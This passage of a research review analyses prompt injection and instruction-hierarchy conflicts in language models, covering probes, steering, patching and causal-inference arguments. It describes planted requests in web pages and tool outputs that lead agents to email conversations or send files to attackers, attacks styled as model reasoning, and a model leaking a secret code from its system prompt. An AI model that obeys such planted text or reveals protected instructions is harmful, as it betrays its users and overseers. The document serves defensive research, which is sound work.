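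On Qwen3-8B, Gupta and Tembey compared probes trained on exposure with probes trained on the attack's final success. The exposure probes reached AUCs of 0.959 to 0.976, and the success probes reached 0.825 to 0.891. They cite a similar result from a study called BASIS, in which a probe for the presence of an injection detected it with an AUC of 1.000 but predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUC of only 0.707. A probe trained on success reached 0.953. Detecting an attack is evidently a different task from predicting its success, even when both probes read the same model.

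Dong and colleagues then looked at 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had just read an injection and the probe had flagged it. GPT-5.4 judged Qwen3-8B's written reasoning and next action.

| Reasoning and action | Turns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the risk, but takes no effective defensive action | 298 | 47.0% |
| Never considers the risk | 196 | 30.9% |
| Mentions the risk and acts safely | 140 | 22.1% |

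The first row is the best evidence here that a model can identify a suspicious instruction without resisting it, but it doesn't mean that 47% of attacks succeeded. The safe turns predicted the attack's eventual failure with 92.9% precision and 47.8% recall, which implies that roughly 140 of the other 494 turns also came from runs where the attack failed.

The second row is harder to classify because the probe detected the injection on those turns, but the reasoning contained no mention of it. The information may have been present without affecting the reasoning, or the probe may have responded to something else that accompanies injections.

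Whenever the probe raised an alarm, the researchers inserted a short reminder at the start of the model's reasoning that it had seen untrusted tool content and must not carry out tasks from it. In difficult test settings, this cut attack success from 47.2% to 2.9% in Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero in Qwen3.5-27B. Inserting the reminder on every turn cut attack success in Qwen3-8B to 3.6%, but it also lowered the model's success on ordinary tasks from 65.6% to 54.3%. When the reminder was inserted only after an alarm, success on ordinary tasks was 69.1%.

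Dong and colleagues interpret the improvement as closing a gap between what the model knows and what it does. But the inserted text both identifies the content as untrusted and gives the rule for handling it, so the model could have lacked either piece of information before. The remaining failures are more informative. In one, the user had asked for a French restaurant in Paris, and after the inserted text the model reasoned correctly about that request but then emailed the conversation to the attacker.

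What the models register varies, and it isn't always the text's source. The researchers asked each model to choose between paired statements at the start of its reasoning and compared the answers with the probe's scores. In Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-27B, the closest match was a statement that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond, which involves the tool role. In Gemma-4-31B, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3, it was a statement about injected instructions influencing the model's own plans. Attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average in those three models, compared with 13.6% in the other five. That fits the idea that information about an attack helps more when it is tied to the next action, although the models also differ in many other ways.

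### Finding the first mistake in the reasoning

Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, used written reasoning to diagnose failures in conflicts between system and user instructions. They divide the process into three stages and assign each failure to the first stage that goes wrong:

1. *Identification:* the reasoning recovers the relevant instructions.
2. *Conflict resolution:* it works out which ones apply under the hierarchy.
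3. *Realisation:* the reply carries out that decision.

The experiments used Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with zero, four or eight ordinary exchanges between the system prompt and the conflicting request. On formatting rules, Qwen mostly failed at conflict resolution when there were no exchanges in between, and increasingly at identification as exchanges were added. On safety rules, such as keeping a password secret, Qwen's failures were still mainly in conflict resolution, and Claude's were mainly in realisation. In one realisation failure, a model wrote that its reply must not contain the secret code "noragrets", then translated its system prompt into pseudocode that included the code.

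If the written reasoning is reliable, a realisation failure is not a failure to recognise the system prompt. An identification failure is also different, because a model that has lost track of an instruction can neither assign it a role nor defer to it. The conflict resolution category combines the two failures in the table about English and French. In some cases the reasoning attributes an instruction to the wrong source, and in others it identifies the source correctly but ranks it wrongly. Counting these cases separately would answer the question directly.

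Kariyappa and Suh also tested whether a model recognizes conflicting instructions by asking it directly. They gave Gemma-4-31B a system prompt that included the rule "Only respond in English", and the user's last message asked for the previous response in French. Compliance with the rule fell from 61.7% after one intervening exchange to zero after eight. When they instead asked the model whether the latest message conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, it was almost always right at every conversation length.

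By eight exchanges, Gemma could still find the rule and identify it as higher priority, but it always answered in French. This looks like a failure to defer to the rule, but the question mentions higher-priority instructions, so it may have prompted a comparison that Gemma doesn't make when answering the user.

The researchers turned this ability into a defence in which the same model checks either the incoming messages or its own draft for conflicts. The better check cut violations of formatting rules by 81 to 99% in three models. It was less effective against attackers who adapted their prompts. The check on incoming messages had flagged almost all the attacks that still succeeded, so in those cases the model followed the lower-priority instruction despite an explicit warning about the conflict.

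### Which studies can tell the failures apart

Separating the two failures requires a measure of recognition that doesn't depend on which instruction wins.

| Study | Measure of recognition | Measure of deference | Can it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng | None independent of the outcome | Constraint followed | No |
| *Do Large Language Models Encode Instruction Overwrites?* | None independent of the outcome | Task carried out | No |
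| Balp-Straffon and colleagues | Effect of moving an instruction to the system message | Constraint followed | Only in part, because the effect could come from position |
| Dong and colleagues | Exposure probe and written reasoning | Next action | Yes for noticing an injection, less clearly for its role |
| Kariyappa and Suh | Written reasoning and direct questions | Final reply | Yes for realisation failures, but conflict resolution mixes them |
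| Yu and colleagues | Probe for instruction or data, with format controlled | Whether an attack succeeds | Yes in principle, but they measured the two on different prompts |

Ye and colleagues also measured both recognition and outcome on the same prompts, comparing role scores with 160 conflict outcomes. Role scores are a weak measure of recognition because they respond to style and position as well as to the tag.

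A better study could fill in the table about English and French with counts for one model. For each conflict, researchers would record the model's reply and ask, in a separate copy of the conversation, which message contained each instruction. They would repeat the test with the two instructions swapped, to identify replies that match the system prompt only because the model prefers that output. If the model named the right source in 95% of conflicts and followed the system prompt in 10%, then in at least 85% it identified the source but failed to defer. A direct question may prompt the model to work out something it otherwise ignores, so the researchers should also compare its answers with those of a role probe tested on mismatched tags and styles.

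## Whether the model acts on what the probe reads

The trials with 212 frames showed that an agent carries out a planted request more often when the request has a high Userness score. Ye and colleagues make the stronger claim that the model obeys *because* it mistakes the text for the user's. However, the same correlations could appear even if the score played no part in the model's decision.

### Two routes from wording to obedience

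The first causal diagram is a single line:

wording → perceived role → obedience

When a passage is written in the style of reasoning, the model represents it as its own reasoning and therefore acts on it. The probe measures this representation.

The second diagram forks at the wording:

wording → perceived role

wording → some other property → obedience

The other property could be how confident the passage sounds, or how much it resembles a command. In that case, the model would still represent the passage as reasoning, and the probe would correctly detect this, but nothing later in the network would use that representation to decide whether to comply. The probe's score and the model's compliance would rise together because the same wording raises both.

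| Comparison | If perceived role drives obedience | If it is a by-product of wording |
|---|---|---|
| Different styles | Score predicts obedience | Score predicts obedience |
| Passages in one style | Score predicts obedience, if it varies enough | Score predicts little, unless the other property varies with it |
| Same text, with perceived role changed inside the model | Obedience changes | Obedience stays the same |

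The last row distinguishes the diagrams best, but it requires a way to change perceived role without changing anything else. Wording could also act partly through perceived role and partly independently of it.

### Readable quantities that a network does not use

The second diagram is a realistic possibility. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, demonstrated something similar in small transformers that they trained on one arithmetic task. The input is a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and the network has to give that digit:

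digit = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient 15.9 rounds down to 15, and the digit is 15. The networks correctly answered 99.83% of problems with combinations of numbers and bases that were absent from their training.

Linear probes recovered the quotient N / B^D from the hidden states at the token for D with an R² of 0.96 (1 is perfect). This suggests that the network computes the quotient there and passes it on to the answer. To test this, Darade and Thorat replaced the information that the answer tokens received from that token with the same information from another problem. If the other problem had N = 100, for example, the quotient would be 6.25, and an answer based on it would change to 6.

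The answers never changed when the two problems differed only in N or only in B, but they switched to those of the other problem 99.84% of the time when the problems differed only in D. The answer tokens were therefore using the digit position from that token and not the quotient, although the same hidden states contained both. The probes also recovered much of the quotient from untrained networks, so some of its readability didn't come from learning the task. The result covers one route through a small network, which might still compute the quotient elsewhere.

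The result was less extreme in the chat model Gemma-2-9B. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for whether a statement is true. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's hidden states into 16,384 features, then ranked the features twice, first by how closely each matched the probe's direction and then by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" depended on it. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

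They then removed features and counted how many answers flipped. Removing features near the top of both rankings flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing an equal number of features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe-only features had the larger effect on the probe's reading, so a feature's effect on the reading was a poor guide to its effect on the answers. Still, removing the probe-only features flipped more answers than removing random ones, and on held-out statements the gap between the first two groups narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%.

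These results set a standard of proof for role probes. An experiment has to change the role representation while keeping the text the same, and obedience has to change with it. An equally large change to something else should not have the same effect. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues more generally that readout and steering together are a stricter test than either alone.

### Mogford's replication

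Mogford tried to apply this kind of test to the attacks that imitate reasoning. He used gpt-oss-20b and 16 harmful requests, each paired with a passage in the style of reasoning and a version of that passage reworded as ordinary prose. The main effects reappeared. The styled passages had higher CoTness, and 75% of the attacks that used them succeeded, compared with 25% of those that used the reworded versions.

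Two observations made Mogford doubt that CoTness was responsible. One was that about 95% of the difference in hidden states between the two versions lay outside the probe's role directions. Hidden states in gpt-oss-20b have 2,880 numbers, so four random directions would capture about 4 / 2,880, or 0.14%, of the squared length of a random difference. If the remaining 5% is also a share of squared length, the role directions captured about 36 times as much, so style and role overlap far more than chance would predict.

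CoTness also stopped predicting success once he compared only passages in the same style. That fits the second diagram, but charlescye's explanation is that CoTness varied too little within each style, which would produce the same result. The sample may also have been too small. If the comparison used the same 16 requests, there were about 12 successes and 4 failures among the styled passages. With so few, a score unrelated to success could easily produce an AUC anywhere from 0.16 to 0.84. Ye and colleagues have 313 passages of each kind, enough for a much better test.

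Mogford next steered the model by adding the probe's reasoning direction to the hidden states, leaving the text unchanged. This raised the CoTness of the reworded passages to about 93%, but they still succeeded only 25% of the time, compared with 75% for styled passages with the same CoTness. Taken alone, this would be good evidence for the second diagram.

But a null result is evidence only if the method could have changed the outcome. Researchers check this with a positive control, an intervention that they expect to work. For his control, Mogford built a direction from the difference between attacks that succeeded and attacks that the model refused, which should have been well suited to changing compliance. Steering the reworded passages towards success changed their success rate from 25% to 19%, and steering the styled ones towards refusal changed theirs from 75% to 62%. With 16 requests,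 those are changes of only one and two attacks, and the first was the opposite of the intended effect. Because the control also failed, Mogford could not infer from the reasoning direction's failure whether CoTness matters, and he withdrew his conclusion that CoTness was a by-product.

He then tried a stronger method, activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run into another. Replacing the states of whole styled passages with those of their reworded versions, at layers 8, 12 and 16, cut the success rate from 75% to 25%. This time the method was clearly strong enough to affect the rate, but random changes of the same size cut it by just as much.

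Patching only the part of the activations that the role probes read had too little effect on behaviour, so he amplified the patch and compared it with an equally amplified random one. The two had no detectably different effect (p = 0.6). At the size needed to affect behaviour, almost any disturbance seemed to stop the attack. Copying activations from the styled passages into the reworded ones would be more informative, because random damage is unlikely to make a failed attack succeed.

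Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, encountered the same difficulty in a different setting. Copying part of Qwen2.5-7B's state from a time-addition problem into a time-subtraction problem raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21. But copying that part from another subtraction problem raised it by 1.34, so the copied state carried general context rather than "addition".

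In one of Quirke's positive controls, a vector raised success on a comparison task from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. A positive control therefore has to resemble the case under study. An attack on a safety rule is more like the second situation, because the model already has a strong tendency to refuse.

Mogford's experiments don't rule out either diagram. Steering was too weak to change behaviour, and patching was too unspecific to show which part of the hidden state mattered. He points out that even a successful positive control would not have fully settled the question, because the model might use some other representation of role instead of the probe's direction.

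### Wording as an instrument

In a reply to the replication, charlescye accepts that the model probably does not act on the probe directions. He describes them as "downstream measurements" of an internal role feature, and says that early steering results by the paper's team looked good but were not robust. He argues that the paper's claim is that role confusion causes prompt injection, which can be true even if nobody has found the direction that controls it. He supports this causal claim with instrumental variables, a method from economics.

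The method estimates the effect of something that researchers can't control directly. Suppose they want to know whether a vaccine prevents flu. They can't compare people who chose the vaccine with people who didn't, because the first group may be more careful in general. But they can send a reminder letter to a random half of the population and let each person choose.

| | No letter | Letter |
|---|---|---|
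| Vaccinated | 30% | 50% |
| Caught flu | 10% | 8% |

The letter raised vaccination by 20 percentage points and lowered flu by 2. If it affected flu only by persuading people to get vaccinated, those extra vaccinations must account for the whole reduction:

effect of vaccination = −2 / 20 = −0.1

The vaccine therefore lowered the risk of flu by 10 percentage points among people whom the letter persuaded to get it. The letter is the instrument. It has to be random and change vaccination, and both conditions are easy to check. It also has to affect flu only through vaccination, a condition called the exclusion restriction. If the letter also advised people to wash their hands, the estimated effect of the vaccine would include the benefit of cleaner hands.

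In the agent experiment, the frame around the planted request corresponds to the letter, perceived role to vaccination, and compliance to flu. Ye and colleagues chose frames at random and never changed the request. Frames that attributed the request to the user tended to raise its Userness. The first two conditions therefore hold reasonably well. Their paper doesn't calculate the ratio, but charlescye considers the design essentially equivalent.

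He defends the third condition by elimination. Compliance can't have caused Userness, because the researchers measured Userness before the model replied. If some hidden factor caused both, that factor would have to meet three requirements:

1. It varies with the real role tag when the text stays the same, since the probe learned from such data.
2. False statements about who is speaking can also produce it.
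3. It affects compliance.

He argues that anything that meets all three is either role identity or part of it. He considers the case weaker for the attacks that use imitated reasoning, where the attack works through style and rewording changes many things at once.

### Does the wording act only through perceived role?

The elimination argument considers one hidden factor that causes both Userness and compliance. But the frame around a request could affect each separately. In the earlier example of a request embedded in program data, the frame could affect Userness and also make the request harder to recognise as a command. This second effect wouldn't have to vary with real role tags, so it could explain the correlation without meeting the argument's first requirement.

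One candidate that meets all three requirements is whether the model treats the text as an instruction. Real user tags usually surround instructions and real tool tags usually surround data, so this property could vary with the tags. A false statement about the speaker could change it, and it clearly affects compliance. Counting it as part of the user role would considerably weaken the claim that the model obeys text because it mistakes who wrote it. That claim is a specific theory of prompt injection, whereas saying that the model obeys text it takes for an instruction is close to a truism.

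In the regression on the agent trials, the frame's stated role still mattered when Userness was held fixed. Changing it from tool to user had as much effect as 25 points of Userness. This is some evidence that frames also work by a route other than perceived role, but it could also be because Userness measures perceived role imperfectly.

That could mean that the frame affects compliance directly, or that Userness is an imperfect measure of perceived role. Suppose a user frame and a tool frame both score 20% Userness, but the model's real tendency to treat the request as the user's is 30% with the user frame and 10% with the tool frame. The stated role would then help predict success even if the frame affected compliance only through perceived role. The regression can't distinguish these explanations, so it neither confirms nor refutes the exclusion restriction.

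This difficulty affects most experiments that change a prompt's wording. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that changing any variable expressed in words also changes the words themselves, so researchers should compare its effect with that of harmless changes to the text. The 212 frames already include many small variations in formatting. If compliance varied as much among frames that state the same role as between frames that state different roles, there would be less reason to attribute the variation to the role itself.

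Comparing different kinds of frame allows a stricter check. Suppose that changing "tool" to "user" in a plain sentence raises Userness by 20 points and compliance by 30, a ratio of 1.5. If the same change in a borrowed message header raised Userness by 10 points and compliance by 30, the ratio would be 3. If the change affects compliance only through what Userness is meant to measure, and the score is accurate, the two ratios should be roughly equal, apart from differences caused by a nonlinear relation between score and compliance. A large difference would suggest that the change also affects compliance in another way or that the score is inaccurate. Similar ratios would support the single-path explanation but not prove it, because both kinds of frame could have the same side effect.

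The exclusion restriction is therefore plausible, but the existing data can't verify it, and the conclusion that role confusion *causes* injections depends on it. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims about the internals of models, calls on researchers to disclose such assumptions, and the reply does make the logic explicit.

### Steering from tool to user

Participants in the July 2026 cohort of CAMBRIA, a programme hosted by the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, ran a more direct test. They used the agent task instead of imitated reasoning, with gpt-oss-20b summarising a web page that contained a planted request. One version of the page attributed the request to the user and another to a tool.

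They recorded the hidden states of the request's tokens at layer 11 in both versions and subtracted the tool average from the user average:

v = (average with user label) − (average with tool label)

They then added *v*, at various strengths, to the request's hidden states in the tool-labeled version. A separate role probe at layer 14 confirmed that Userness rose, coming close to 100% when the added vector was less than half as long as the hidden state. Compliance rose steadily with the strength of the vector, from near 0 to nearly 80%. Steering in the opposite direction brought compliance down to near 0.

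The team ran 50 trials at each strength, and 20 at each strength for a random control vector. If 40 of the 50 trials succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would be about 66% to 90%. If none of the 20 control trials succeeded, the interval would extend up to about 17%, still far below 80%.

The rise in compliance is much stronger evidence than the fall. Random damage can easily stop an agent from completing a task, as Mogford's patching showed for attacks, so a low success rate might only mean that the steering disrupted the model. But random damage is very unlikely to make an agent find a file and send it somewhere over several steps. The rise therefore shows that something in *v* causes compliance, which neither the correlations nor the replication could establish.

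The study may have succeeded where Mogford failed because the two tasks differ. An agent with permission to run commands will often send a file if it believes the user wants this, so changing the apparent speaker may be enough. But a model should refuse a harmful question even from a user. The CAMBRIA team offer two further explanations, that training optimises a probe's direction for prediction rather than control, and that style may be too complex for a single direction. The first is consistent with the finding that, in Llama-3.1-8B, steering along the direction that best separated conflict outcomes barely changed them. Nobody has yet shown a comparable steering effect for CoTness.

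### Role, or "this is an instruction"?

The experiment left the text unchanged during steering, but the vector itself came from a difference in wording. It contains whatever differs between the two labelled versions, which might be written as

v = source + instruction + format

In *v*, "source" represents who is speaking, "instruction" marks the text as something to carry out, and "format" covers everything else about the labels. A rise in Userness shows that steering changed what the probe measures, but not that the source part of *v* produced the compliance. The exclusion problem that applied to the frame now applies to the vector, whose other two parts could also be responsible. A random control can't solve this, because a random vector lacks all three parts.

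Separating source from instruction requires text in which they come apart.

| | To be carried out | Only to be read |
|---|---|---|
| From the user | A request | A letter that the user pastes in for proofreading |
| From a tool | A step in a tutorial that the user asked the agent to follow | An ordinary web page |

The average difference between the rows would give a vector for source, and the average difference between the columns would give one for instruction. Researchers could scale the two vectors to the same length and add each one separately to the activations for the same planted request. If only the source vector raised compliance, that would be good evidence for the theory of role confusion. If only the instruction vector did, the user label was probably working by making the text look like a command. The two vectors might also be nearly identical, since users give most of the instructions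 in training.

Yu and colleagues tested something close to the instruction vector. Their direction separates instructions from data when all the text is in user messages, so a difference in role tags can't explain it. In one experiment on Qwen-2.5-7B, they used pairs of requests, one for a weather report and one for a calculation, and replaced only the hidden state's coordinate along this direction. At layers 18 to 22, this switched the model's choice of tool in 82% to 98% of pairs, while replacing everything except that coordinate switched it in only 4% to 7%. Replacing the coordinate at layers 8 to 16 never switched the choice, although probes could already distinguish instructions from data in the earlier layers.

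Both prompts in each pair were instructions, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks that the late layers use the distinction between instructions and data. A direction that represented only that distinction should have had little to do with the choice between a weather tool and a calculator, so it evidently carries other information, perhaps about which action comes next. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures sensitivity to the direction and doesn't isolate role. The same caution applies to the CAMBRIA vector, whose label also comes from the data used to build it.

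Their tests on attacked agents address obedience more directly. In 240 runs on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, they reduced the hidden state's position along a chosen direction at layer 20 whenever it was above the average for harmless prompts.

| Direction reduced | Attack success, Qwen-2.5-7B | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 32.5% |
| Random | 34.2% | 32.1% |
| Instruction minus data | 33.8% | 31.6% |
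| Successful minus failed attacks | 21.2% | 19.5% |

(For Llama, they chose a layer specific to that model.)

The instruction direction did no better than a random one at reducing attack success. Unlike Mogford's null result, this one had a positive control that worked, since the direction built from attack outcomes cut attack success by 13 points in both models. In Qwen, reducing the instruction direction made almost no difference, even though it was readable at the same layer and had predicted attack success fairly well there in the AgentDojo runs described earlier.

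The null result is limited because the researchers estimated the direction from short prompts, and the same distinction might lie along a different direction in a long agent run. On short synthetic attacks, reducing the estimated direction at layer 24 did lower the attack success rate against Qwen, from 46% to 26%. Even directions that work well transfer poorly. One built from synthetic tool outputs cut the attack success rate in that setting from 85.2% to 15.4% but barely changed the rates for attacks on the Slack tasks and on stored memory. The CAMBRIA vector comes from one model and one planted request, so it also needs testing on requests and tasks not used to build it.
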